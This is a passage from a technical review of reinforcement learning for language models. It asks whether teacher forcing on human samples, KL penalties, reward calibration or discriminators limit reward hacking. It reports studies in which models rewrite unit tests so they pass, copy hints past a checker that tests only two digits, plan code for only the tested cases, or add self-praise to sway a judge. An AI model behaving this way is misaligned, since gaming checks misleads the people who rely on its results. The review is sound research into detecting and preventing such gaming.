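| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The swapped loss lacks the KL penalty's main advantage, which is its strength against rare exploits. The table's figures are only a guide because they treat an answer as a single choice. Real programs add up a loss for every token, and the resulting gradient doesn't exactly match that of any KL divergence between whole answers.

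### What GRPO's scaling does to the human term

The rule that $\lambda$ must match the reward gap also depends on raw rewards, and GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation. In the example that deviation is $0.5\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the gap of 0.5 cancels. In a large group, the reward lowers the log-odds of the honest output at a rate of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, while the human term raises them at a rate of $\lambda(1-p)$. The two balance when

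$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \lambda^2$$

When advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, a weight of 0.5 leaves the exploit at 80 percent instead of removing it, a weight of 1 leaves it at 50 percent, and a weight of 3 leaves it at 10 percent. No fixed weight removes it completely, because a rare exploit makes the standard deviation small and so has a large advantage whenever the model samples it. Without the division, the earlier rule applies again.

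Weights based on the reward, as in human-reference injection, are a bigger problem. Suppose four of five rollouts are honest and score 0.5, and the fifth is the exploit and scores 1.0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the exploit gets an advantage of +2. The human text also scores 0.5, which gives it a weight of −0.2 after the factor of 0.4. The update therefore moves the model away from the human text just as the exploit appears. Setting negative weights to zero prevents that, but then the human text has no influence.

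The same happens with any exploit common enough to raise the rollouts' average score above the human text's. If an exploit scores below the human text, the weight stays positive, so the injection can still help. But Rajendhran and colleagues also omit the KL penalty, so neither that penalty nor the human text would restrain a policy that exploited their judge successfully enough.

### A supervised loss against an overestimated reward

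*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that imitation can protect against a faulty reward. It studies a model trained on $N$ comparisons, each recording which of two answers people preferred. Many reward functions fit such data about equally well but give different scores to answers unlike any in the dataset. A model trained on one of these functions can drift towards answers that the function scores too highly.

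Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward function:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right] - \eta\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{frozen}}) + L_D(r) \right\}$$

$L_D(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the recorded preferences. $\pi_{\text{base}}$ supplies answers to compare with the policy's, such as the preferred answers in the dataset, and $\eta$ sets how much worse a reward function may fit the preferences in order to score the policy lower. If no comparisons in the data support an answer's high reward, another reward function can give that answer a lower reward without fitting the data any worse.

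Under certain conditions the maximum and the minimum can change places. The best policy for a given $r$ then follows from the formula of Korbak and colleagues, which one can also solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{frozen}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

When this goes back into the objective, the terms with $Z$ cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains to be minimised is

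$$\eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[-\log \pi(y' \mid x)\right] + L_D\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{frozen}}}\right)$$

The first term is a supervised loss, teacher forcing on the comparison answers. The second is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs without rollouts or a separate reward model. The supervised loss arises from the search for an unfavourable reward function, so Liu and colleagues call it an implicit adversarial regulariser.

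In a small example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. DPO drives the second answer's probability to zero but doesn't determine how the first and third share the rest, so the third could end up with half. Adding teacher forcing on the first answer moves all the probability to the first.

The theorem bounds how much true reward the learned policy loses against another policy $\pi$. With high probability the loss is at most

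$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{frozen}})\right]}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the class of reward functions. The bound needs several assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference in true reward.
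- The true reward belongs to the class of functions under consideration, all of which lie between 0 and $R$.
- The dataset covers the policy $\pi$ well enough for the coefficient $C$ to be finite. $C$ compares the possible error in judging that policy's answers with the error on the recorded pairs.
- For the swap of maximum and minimum, the class is compact and satisfies a condition close to convexity, as linear reward models can.

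Quadrupling the data halves the bound, but the bound can still be large because the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 14 for $R = 1$ and about 22,000 for $R = 5$. The theorem shows that the learned policy approaches any policy the data cover, but it doesn't limit the probability of a particular exploit.

GPT-4 preferred the version with the supervised loss to plain DPO in 56 percent of cases for one model family and 54 percent for another, both with about seven billion parameters. Each figure is based on 150 examples, so chance alone could shift it by about 4 points. The supervised loss also kept the preferred training answers more probable than plain DPO did. Liu and colleagues take that as a sign of less overoptimisation, but the loss also directly trains the model to make those answers more probable.

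None of this carries over to GRPO with a judge model. The derivation needs a set of candidate reward functions that the preference data narrow down, but GRPO maximises one given reward. The theory also makes the supervised weight $\eta\beta$ shrink in proportion to $1/N$ because more comparisons leave less doubt about the reward, whereas more training stories don't make a judge more accurate. The KL term has to stay because the formula for the best policy depends on it. So the theorem supports adding imitation to a KL penalty in preference training, but not replacing the penalty with imitation.

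### When the errors in the reward have heavy tails

The KL penalty also has a theoretical weakness. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as true utility plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. Their frequency falls at least exponentially with their size if the error is light-tailed, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

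"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and almost no KL divergence from the frozen model. Suppose the frozen model's answers have a reward error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy produces such answers with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. Each contributes a reward of at least $t$, so the average reward rises by about 10 whatever the value of $t$. When $t$ is 1,000, these make up 1 percent of the policy's answers and the KL divergence is 0.15. When $t$ is a million, they make up one in 100,000 and the divergence is 0.0003. The penalty is then negligible, the reward is high and the true utility has hardly changed. If the errors had an exponential tail, with probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, the divergence would stay near 10 in both cases.

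The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may never produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence grow together. They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They searched for token sequences with very high scores and found nothing dangerous. A policy that wrote the best sequence 1 percent of the time would gain 0.03 in reward at a divergence of 13.

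The guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the error to be independent of the true utility, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is in practice. They suspect that this dependence explains why other researchers have seen quality fall under reward models whose scores appear light-tailed.

They leave open whether some other restraint would do better against heavy tails. A likelihood term on human samples doesn't. If a policy gives extreme texts a probability of $a$ and scales everything else down evenly, every human text keeps a fraction $1-a$ of its probability, and the cost is

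$$-\lambda \log(1-a) \approx \lambda a$$

For the policy with $t = 1{,}000$, the human term's penalty is $0.01\lambda$, about a fifteenth of the KL penalty at an equal coefficient, and it shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The human term's penalty doesn't depend on how rare the extreme texts were under the frozen model, so it also fails against unbounded errors with light tails, where the KL penalty still works.

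A bounded reward rules out this kind of failure. Rajendhran and colleagues clip their rewards to between −2 and 2, and GRPO also limits the advantage of any rollout in a group of five to at most 2, however extreme its score. For judged stories, the two-output example is the more realistic worry, because an exploit there needs a lead of only 0.5.

### Why recent recipes drop the penalty

Developers have several reasons for training without a KL penalty, and most apply to tasks with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for models that reason at length about mathematics, argues that such a model has to move far from its starting point, so penalizing distance makes little sense. The reward in *DAPO* comes from a rule that checks the final answer. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement. Omitting the penalty also avoids running the frozen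 model on every rollout.

Lambert adds that developers of models that use tools now worry less about the trained model's distance from the initial model than about its distance from the copy that produces the rollouts. The trained model and the rollout copy diverge when an answer takes many turns or when separate programs handle sampling and training. In TMax, the recipe for terminal agents, instabilities increased beyond ten turns and were absent below five. A penalty measured from the initial model does not address this mismatch, so recent recipes mask the tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies.

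On-policy training also keeps the model fairly close to its starting point without a KL penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those nearest the original model. From an ablation, they attributed this entirely to training on the model's own samples. The model didn't generate the human samples, so adding them may weaken this effect. A recipe that needs no penalty when training only on rollouts may therefore need one when human samples are added.

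Dropping the penalty has drawbacks even when answers can be checked. *APO* (2025), which trains models on images and text, compared runs with and without it on visual mathematics. The run without the penalty learned faster and scored higher at most steps, but its score later declined while the other kept rising. It also did consistently worse on general benchmarks, which *APO* attributes to forgetting. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point to a loss of variety, since nothing in the objective preserves it when $\beta = 0$. If all correct answers to a question earn the same reward, a model can earn the maximum by always giving the same one.

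Their alternative is to train toward the frozen model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. Minimizing forward KL to that target keeps more of the different correct answers, while minimizing reverse KL makes a single attempt more likely to succeed. A loss term on human samples also uses forward KL, but it preserves the variety of the human texts. The story data has only one story per prompt, so there isn't much variety to preserve for any given prompt.

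Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that omitting the KL penalty risks reward hacking when a reward model or a judge supplies the score. They propose a third kind of restraint, which penalises the size of the policy gradient and doesn't tie the model to any texts. The theory is that exploits tend to be narrow peaks, where a small change in the model alters the reward sharply. This theory assumes continuous actions rather than tokens, and they don't claim that the method prevents a model from settling on a broad region where the reward is wrong.

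### Using both anchors

A developer can use the KL penalty and the human term together. OpenAI did something similar with its 2022 model InstructGPT, adding a likelihood term on pretraining text to a KL-penalised reward. According to Lambert's slides, the added term was meant to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks, so it used general text rather than answers to the training prompts.

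In the two-output example, with both terms in the objective, the best policy satisfies

$$\log \frac{1-p}{p} = \log \frac{0.01}{0.99} + \frac{1}{\beta}\left(0.5 - \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

The human term in effect subtracts $\lambda/p$ from the reward gap before the penalty acts on it. With both coefficients at 0.1, $p = 0.73$ and the exploit falls to 27 percent, compared with 60 percent under the penalty alone and 80 percent under the human term alone. The combination works well because the exploit's odds grow exponentially with the gap, so even a modest reduction in the gap matters. With the swapped KL loss from the GRPO pseudocode, the exploit would still reach 60 percent, so it is worth checking which loss the training program computes when combining the two anchors.

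The anchors can also oppose each other. Suppose the two outputs earn the same reward and the frozen model writes the human one only 1 percent of the time. The human term alone would raise that probability to 100 percent. With a KL penalty of equal weight, it stops at about 28 percent, because the penalty applies to any departure from the frozen model, including a move towards human writing. This could be a serious drawback for stories, since the human texts are meant to teach the model what it doesn't already do.

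The usual way to avoid the conflict is to make the frozen copy after supervised fine-tuning on human texts, so that it already assigns them a reasonable probability. For the story data, the KL penalty would then keep the model close to the imitation-trained model, which wrote far worse stories than the base model.

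## Whether human samples limit reward hacking

The argument that human samples limit reward hacking has three premises: the samples don't contain the exploit, making them more likely makes the exploit less likely, and their weight in training is large enough to compete with the reward the exploit earns. Each premise holds in some settings and fails in others.

### Do human texts contain the exploit?

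Some exploits never occur in human writing, but others are ordinary features of human writing that the model overuses. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories that a judge model would prefer to human ones. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 percent of human stories. Training on human stories also makes ominous stories more likely, because some human stories are ominous.

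Even a small share of exploits in the human texts weakens the protection considerably. Take the earlier example with two outputs, where the exploit earns $\Delta = 0.5$ more than the honest output. If a share $h$ of human texts contains the exploit and the model writes it with probability $q$, the objective is

$$J(q) = \Delta\, q + \lambda \left[\, h \log q + (1-h) \log (1-q) \,\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the maximum is at $q = \sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the fraction of human texts that contain the exploit and $q$ is the fraction of the model's texts that do. The exploit therefore disappears if no human texts contain it, but if 10 percent do, the model ends up writing it 32 percent of the time.

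Exploits can also begin in a model's reasoning. Current models usually reason before they answer, but people who write stories or fix bugs rarely record their thinking. Suppose a model reasons that the tests cover only two cases and then writes code that handles only those two. Training on a person's code placed directly after the prompt raises the probability of good code with no reasoning before it, a format the model doesn't use. This training doesn't directly discourage the plan or the code that follows from it. A developer can put a synthetic reasoning trace before the human text, as Rajendhran and colleagues did for their stories, but then the example of honest reasoning comes from a model rather than a person.

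### Which texts lose probability?

Teacher forcing lowers the raw scores of competing tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. It therefore lowers the scores of an exploit's tokens a lot if the model already writes the exploit often, but hardly at all if the model writes it once in 10,000 answers. Training on human samples counteracts an exploit once it has spread, but doesn't stop the model from finding it.

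The human text also counteracts the exploit only at the tokens where the two differ. For example, a model might write a good story and then add a paragraph praising it to influence the judge. The human story differs from this only at the end-of-text token, so training on the thousands of tokens before it does not discourage the added praise. Token weights such as those in GOLD and CHORD make this worse because they shrink as the token's probability falls. Once the model ends its stories without the praise only 1 percent of the time, the end-of-text token gets about a hundredth of the weight it would have under plain teacher forcing.

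Many training prompts have no human sample. If only half the prompts have one, and the model behaves the same way on all of them, the effective weight is half of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in the two-output example, this reduces the honest output's share from 20 percent to 10 percent. If the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it can learn to write honestly on those with human samples and exploit the scorer on the rest.

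### Is the weight large enough?

With raw rewards, a fixed weight on human samples limits reward hacking only if it matches the extra reward the exploit earns, and under GRPO's scaling even that isn't enough. Reward-based weights, as in human-reference injection, shrink as exploits become more common and can turn negative.

Tasks with a pass-or-fail checker are easier in one respect, because an exploit can't score higher than a correct answer. Let $g$ be the probability of a correct answer and $q$ that of an exploit, both with a reward of 1, and suppose all human samples are correct. The objective is

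$$J = g + q + \lambda \log g$$

Moving probability from the exploit to correct answers improves the last term without reducing the reward, so the maximum is at $g = 1$ for any positive $\lambda$.

Suppose a model can control whether it attempts a problem honestly but not whether the attempt succeeds. If honest attempts succeed with probability $a$, the exploit earns $1 - a$ more reward on average, which is 0.8 for a model that solves 20 percent of problems and 0.4 for one that solves 60 percent. A weight of 0.5 on the human term would keep about 63 percent of attempts honest in the first case and all of them in the second. The human term is thus weakest early in training, when the exploit's advantage is largest.

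### The 2017 summarisation experiment

The most direct test, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), predates large language models. It trained a small recurrent network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in the same order, with the human one. The baseline was the score of the summary that the network produced by always choosing its most probable word. The mixed loss was the weighted average introduced earlier, $\gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{XENT}}$, with $\gamma = 0.9984$. Relative to the reward term, the human summary has a weight of about 0.0016. If ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1, a sampled summary that beats the baseline by 0.1 counts about 62 times as much as the human one.

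They first trained the network by likelihood alone. From that starting point, one run continued with the reward alone and another with the mixture. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers then rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
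| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone led to reward hacking: it gave the highest ROUGE-L but by far the least readable summaries, which tended to end in truncated sentences. One summary of a motor-racing report ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, against 44 for the mixture's summary of the same article. Mixing in human-written samples restored readability completely and kept ROUGE above the level of likelihood training.

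Both runs started from the imitation-trained network, so imitation before reinforcement learning did not prevent the hacking, while continued imitation apparently did. However, the mixture also raised ROUGE-L less, by 1.4 points over the starting point compared with 3.6 for the reward alone. Stopping the reward-only run at the same ROUGE-L might have given equally readable summaries, but Paulus and colleagues do not report that comparison. On a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, the mixture nearly matched the reward-only run's ROUGE-L (43.10 against 43.27), though they give no human ratings for that dataset.

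Such a small weight was surprisingly effective. The reward-only model scored about 0.02 higher than the mixture in ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the exploit were a single choice, the two-output formula would give the honest style a share of only $0.0016/0.022$, or about 7 percent. But a summary involves a choice at every word, and a habit of breaking off sentences makes the human text less likely at many of them, so the formula probably understates the human term's effect. Training may also have ended well before the balance point.

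ROUGE, like GLEU in Google's translation system, always gives the human text a perfect score, so no exploit can score higher. With a judge model, an exploit might score higher than the human text.

Later summarisation work adopted the mixture without retesting it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization* (2022) includes the likelihood term because ROUGE alone may cause too much repetition. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) links the very high $\gamma$ to the shortcomings of ROUGE. This seems backwards, since a higher $\gamma$ gives ROUGE more influence. Paulus and colleagues say $\gamma$ compensates for the different sizes of the two losses.

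### Real data in the training of video models

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests the same idea at a much larger scale on diffusion models, which generate a picture or video by removing noise step by step. Ordinary training adds random noise to a real video and teaches the network to predict that noise. Minimising the prediction error is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the real data to the model, so this loss is the counterpart of teacher forcing.

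Their method, DDRL (data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning), adds that loss to a GRPO-style update. For each prompt $c$, the model generates eight videos, and the program minimises

$$L = \left\| \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t, t, c) - \epsilon \right\|^2 - A \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{t+1}, c), \qquad A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\beta \cdot \text{std}}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_t$ is a real video with noise $\epsilon$ added, $x_t$ is a stage in generating one of the model's own videos, and $\beta$ is 0.01. The first term weights every real video equally, regardless of the score the reward model would give it.

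Ye and colleagues prove that the optimum of their objective has the same form as that of a KL penalty, with the data distribution in place of the frozen model. The proof requires passing the reward through the function $-e^{-x}$, but their code omits this step. Without it, the code simply swaps in a forward KL, which they warn leads to a different optimum. The theorem therefore doesn't describe the models they tested. The omission makes their experiments more useful for studying whether human samples limit reward hacking, because the code they ran is closer to a plain sum of reward and imitation.

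Even the ideal optimum protects only against outputs that are rare in the data. *GARDO* (2025), another paper on image models, derives from the corresponding formula for a KL penalty that if the frozen model gives two outputs equal probability, only their rewards determine which one the trained model prefers. The same follows here for two outputs that are equally common in the data.

Ye and colleagues attribute the usual KL penalty's failures to comparing the trained and frozen models on the trained model's own outputs. As training makes these outputs less like the data the frozen model learned from, the frozen model's probabilities for them become unreliable. In a run with a strong penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), the KL divergence levelled off midway, yet noise textures later appeared in the videos. A loss on real data avoids this problem because it evaluates the model only on real videos.

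They trained 2- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, an NVIDIA video model, using two reward models. They compared DDRL with DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, and FlowGRPO, which has one. Because rewards can be misleading, fifteen researchers also made about 9,600 comparisons between pairs of videos without knowing which method had made each video. The table shows one of the eight settings, in which the smaller model generates video from text and is trained with the VideoAlign reward. The last column is the percentage of comparisons with DDRL that a method won, minus the percentage it lost.

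| Method | Reward | Votes against DDRL |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.408 | −22.9 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – |

DanceGRPO earned more reward than DDRL, but voters preferred DDRL's videos to those of every alternative in all eight settings, by margins of 3.1 to 22.9 points. Despite its high reward, DanceGRPO also followed the prompt less closely than the original model did, while DDRL improved all three components of the reward.

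The data need not come from the real world. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues trained an image model to render legible text, using images sampled from the original model as the anchor. DDRL raised measured text accuracy from 0.566 to 0.823, slightly below DanceGRPO (0.846) and FlowGRPO (0.845). Voters preferred DDRL to DanceGRPO by 53 points and to FlowGRPO by 22, because the other methods produced simplified pictures with large captions in the middle. The protection seems to depend on having a fixed set of ordinary outputs, not on who or what made them. If this carried over to text, a developer could get much of the protection without human writing, by teacher forcing on samples from the frozen model.

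The results may not carry over to language models. Video models drift through a continuous space over many small steps, and much of the visible hacking consisted of blur, grid patterns and garish colours, which have no obvious equivalent in prose. The practical suggestion to monitor loss on real data does translate easily. When a trained video model's loss on real data had risen by more than 10 percent, its outputs were mostly hacked. A developer can track a language model's loss on held-out human texts with little compute, whether or not those texts enter the update.

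### Rewarding the same score as a human text

Human texts can also limit hacking by changing the reward instead of adding a likelihood term. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed RCfD (reward calibration from demonstration), which rewards an answer for scoring the same as the human sample $y^*$:

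$$R_{\text{RCfD}}(x,y) = -\left( R(x,y) - R(x,y^*) \right)^2$$

If the human text scores 4, an exploit that scores 10 gets a reward of −36, while an answer that scores 4 gets the maximum reward of 0. Scoring above the human level therefore no longer increases the reward. This also rules out real improvement beyond that level, and a developer may not want that restriction.

In their film-review task, a seven-billion-parameter model continued the openings of positive reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the reward. With that reward alone and no KL penalty, the model reached nearly the highest possible scores, but a judge model rated the naturalness of its text close to zero. RCfD produced text about as natural as supervised fine-tuning did and succeeded at the task more often. A KL penalty could match RCfD, but only after a search over coefficients.

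RCfD's weakness is that it accepts any text with the right reward, regardless of how the text earns it. When summarizing Reddit posts, it produced summaries with an average reward of 4.17, close to the human summaries' 4.14, but they averaged 138 tokens while the human ones averaged 40. The extra length barely lowered the reward, so matching the human reward did not correct it. Rita and colleagues then added length as a second reward to match, which brought the average down to 39 tokens, but this fix works only once the developer knows what the exploit is.

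RCfD requires a human sample for every prompt. It also never trains the model on the human text, so its results don't show whether teacher forcing would have the same effect. A judge model, rather than people, scored quality on both tasks.

### Multiplying the checker's verdict by a discriminator

Damani and colleagues combine a checker with a discriminator like the one in the 2017 dialogue system, where it provided the entire reward. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), uses the reward

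$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ passes the checker}\,] \cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration, and $\phi$ extracts the part of the answer that the discriminator sees. GRPO trains the model on this reward with a KL penalty, while the discriminator keeps training on the model's latest answers. If $\rho$ is the distribution of those features among demonstrations and $\pi$ their distribution among the model's accepted answers, the best possible discriminator is $D = \rho/(\rho + \pi)$, and the expected reward is

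$$P(\text{pass}) \cdot \sum_z \frac{\pi(z)\, \rho(z)}{\pi(z) + \rho(z)}$$

The sum reaches its maximum of one half when the two distributions are equal. The model therefore does best by passing the checker as often as possible with answers that look like the demonstrations.

An exploit earns less of this reward as it becomes more common in the model's answers. Suppose 10 percent of demonstrations contain an exploit. When 90 percent of the model's accepted answers contain it, the ideal discriminator gives those answers $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and honest answers 0.9. When the exploit's share of accepted answers falls to 10 percent, both get 0.5, so the discriminator no longer favors honest answers.

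Damani and colleagues tested for reward hacking with Countdown-Code, a task in which a model must combine three or four integers to reach a target. The prompt includes an empty solution file and a test file, and the model returns both. The model is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but the checker runs whatever test the model returns, so the model can earn the reward by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers measured true accuracy by running the solutions against the original test.

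They first fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on demonstrations by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 10 percent of which tampered with the test. Every method started from this model, which solved about 20 percent of the problems. When trained with GRPO on the checker's reward, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and learned to edit the test. With VARL, true accuracy rose to 60 percent, nearly as high as in a run trained on the original test, and the hacking rate was 1 percent. Hacking appeared around step 30 but soon fell back to almost zero, presumably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

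Damani and colleagues also trained on the checker's reward with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and all three runs hacked more than 96 percent of the time. They conclude that a KL penalty on individual tokens can't capture properties of a whole answer. But the comparison only shows that weak penalties fail, which was predictable. By the earlier formula for raw rewards, a lead of 0.5 at $\beta = 0.01$ multiplies the odds of an exploit by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The frozen model had also learned from demonstrations that included hacks, so even a strong penalty would have held the trained model near a policy that sometimes hacks.

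Training on the discriminator alone produced little hacking but also little improvement in accuracy. Adding the discriminator's score to the checker's reward worked much less well than multiplying the two. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.05 to a hack that passes the checker and 0.9 to an honest attempt, and honest attempts succeed 20 percent of the time. Adding gives the hack 1.05 and the honest attempt 1.1 on average, which are nearly equal. Multiplying gives them 0.05 and 0.18. With multiplication, any hack that the discriminator recognises gets almost no reward, and no coefficient has to be set.

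VARL produced fewer hacks than the theory predicts, since an ideal discriminator would accept hacks at the rate they appear in the demonstrations. With 60 percent accuracy and a 1 percent hacking rate, about 2 percent of accepted answers were hacks, well below the 10 percent in the demonstrations. Perhaps the model edited the test in a way that looked different from o4-mini's edits.

Two other tasks used human demonstrations. In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent while keeping its edits about as small as people's, whereas plain reinforcement learning tended to rewrite the whole program. In story writing, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent. Training on the judge's reward alone raised it slightly more, but about 30 percent of the resulting stories were overwritten, compared with almost none under any other method. These results measure style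 more than hacking, but the judged story task is the closest of the three to human-reference injection.

The method depends heavily on the discriminator's input. When given full stories, the discriminator relied on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues therefore gave it summaries of plot, style and tone written by another model. In the bug-fixing and Countdown tasks, it received the final answer but not the reasoning, so the reward doesn't directly restrain what the model plans there. Damani and colleagues also report that adversarial training remained somewhat unstable despite considerable engineering effort, and they don't claim that VARL will always prevent hacking.

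### Imitation before reinforcement learning

The runs on Countdown-Code and the 2017 summaries suggest that imitating first and then training on a flawed reward gives little protection against reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) provides another example, in which a model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

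They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent answers that the checker rejects, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. GRPO raised the share of test answers that the checker accepted to 99.4 percent, but reduced the share that were correct to 2.2 percent.

Half of the acceptable answers in the imitation data were hacks, so this isn't a fair test of honest demonstrations, but it does show how much the starting point matters. In a simplified setting without a language model, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of hacks among accepted answers. When hacks started at 10 percent, reward and correctness rose together. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. Hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a common hack tends to reinforce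 itself.

Imitating clean demonstrations before reinforcement learning can thus help by making hacks rare at the start, but the protection depends on how rare they are at that point, and nothing renews it during reinforcement learning. Human samples in the update keep pushing the model towards correct answers throughout training. On this task, a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward, so the push would only have to break a tie. Moya and colleagues did not try adding human samples to the update.

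They also prove a limit on what any method can do with the checker's verdicts alone. Two tasks can have identical checkers but differ in which accepted answers are correct, and training then produces the same record in both. A rule that uses only this record can't be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. The limit applies to regularisation, including penalties that depend only on the model and the checker.

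Human samples can get around that limit if someone knows they are correct, because they then add information the checker doesn't have. Samples known only to pass the checker don't add this information. Moya and colleagues instead audited accepted answers for true correctness and pushed the model away from the hacks they found. Auditing identifies the exploit the model is using, whereas a human sample only provides an alternative to it. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2 percent, and auditing a quarter of them gave 95.2 percent.

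### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests weighted teacher forcing on its own as a defence against reward hacking in a current language model. Paulus and colleagues did so in a small network from 2017, and Ye and colleagues tested its counterpart in video models. RCfD and VARL are more recent, but they use demonstrations to change the reward. The story-writing comparison by Rajendhran and colleagues scored its models with the training rubric, so the scores can't show whether a model exploited that rubric.

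Countdown-Code would suit this experiment because it has demonstrations, a known exploit and an independent measure of true accuracy. Starting from the same model, one run would use GRPO alone and others would add teacher forcing on the demonstrations at several fixed weights. Removing the demonstrations that tamper with the test would show how much clean data matters, and withholding demonstrations for half of the prompts would show whether honest behaviour extends to prompts without them. The comparison should also match runs at equal measured reward, because a run that has only learned more slowly could otherwise appear to hack less.

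## Whether human samples restore a model after training breaks down

The second claim for human samples is that they let a model recover after training breaks down. That can mean preventing a breakdown, restarting a stalled run whose model is still sound, or repairing a model whose outputs have already degenerated, and each needs a different experiment. Several papers test restarting, though mostly with demonstrations from a stronger model. A few test prevention, and none seems to test repair.

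### Kinds of breakdown

In the mildest kind of breakdown, every rollout for a prompt fails, so the rewards are all equal and the prompt gives GRPO no learning signal. This is common when a model is small for its task. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a small model failed all eight rollouts on nearly half of a batch of 256 mathematics questions.

A model's answers can also become less varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward is enough to cause this, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) identifies the same drawback in the basic policy gradient. For an answer with probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ with respect to the answer's raw score is $p_i(r_i - J)$, so a common answer gets a larger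 update than an equally good rare one. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and all the others are wrong, $J$ is 0.4 and the gradients are 0.18 and 0.06. Over many steps, the first answer displaces the second. Once the model writes nearly the same answer every time, the rewards in each group tie again.

Outputs can also turn to gibberish or shrink to almost nothing. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools over several turns. At first, fragments of the markers that delimit tool calls appeared in its ordinary replies. Later, whole outputs consisted of little more than a marker that opens a tool call and one that ends the message.

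The last kind of breakdown is a software fault in which the program that samples the rollouts and the one that trains the model compute different probabilities for the same tokens. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, describes this mismatch alongside collapsing entropy in a model that answers questions by searching.

### Why a human sample can end a stall

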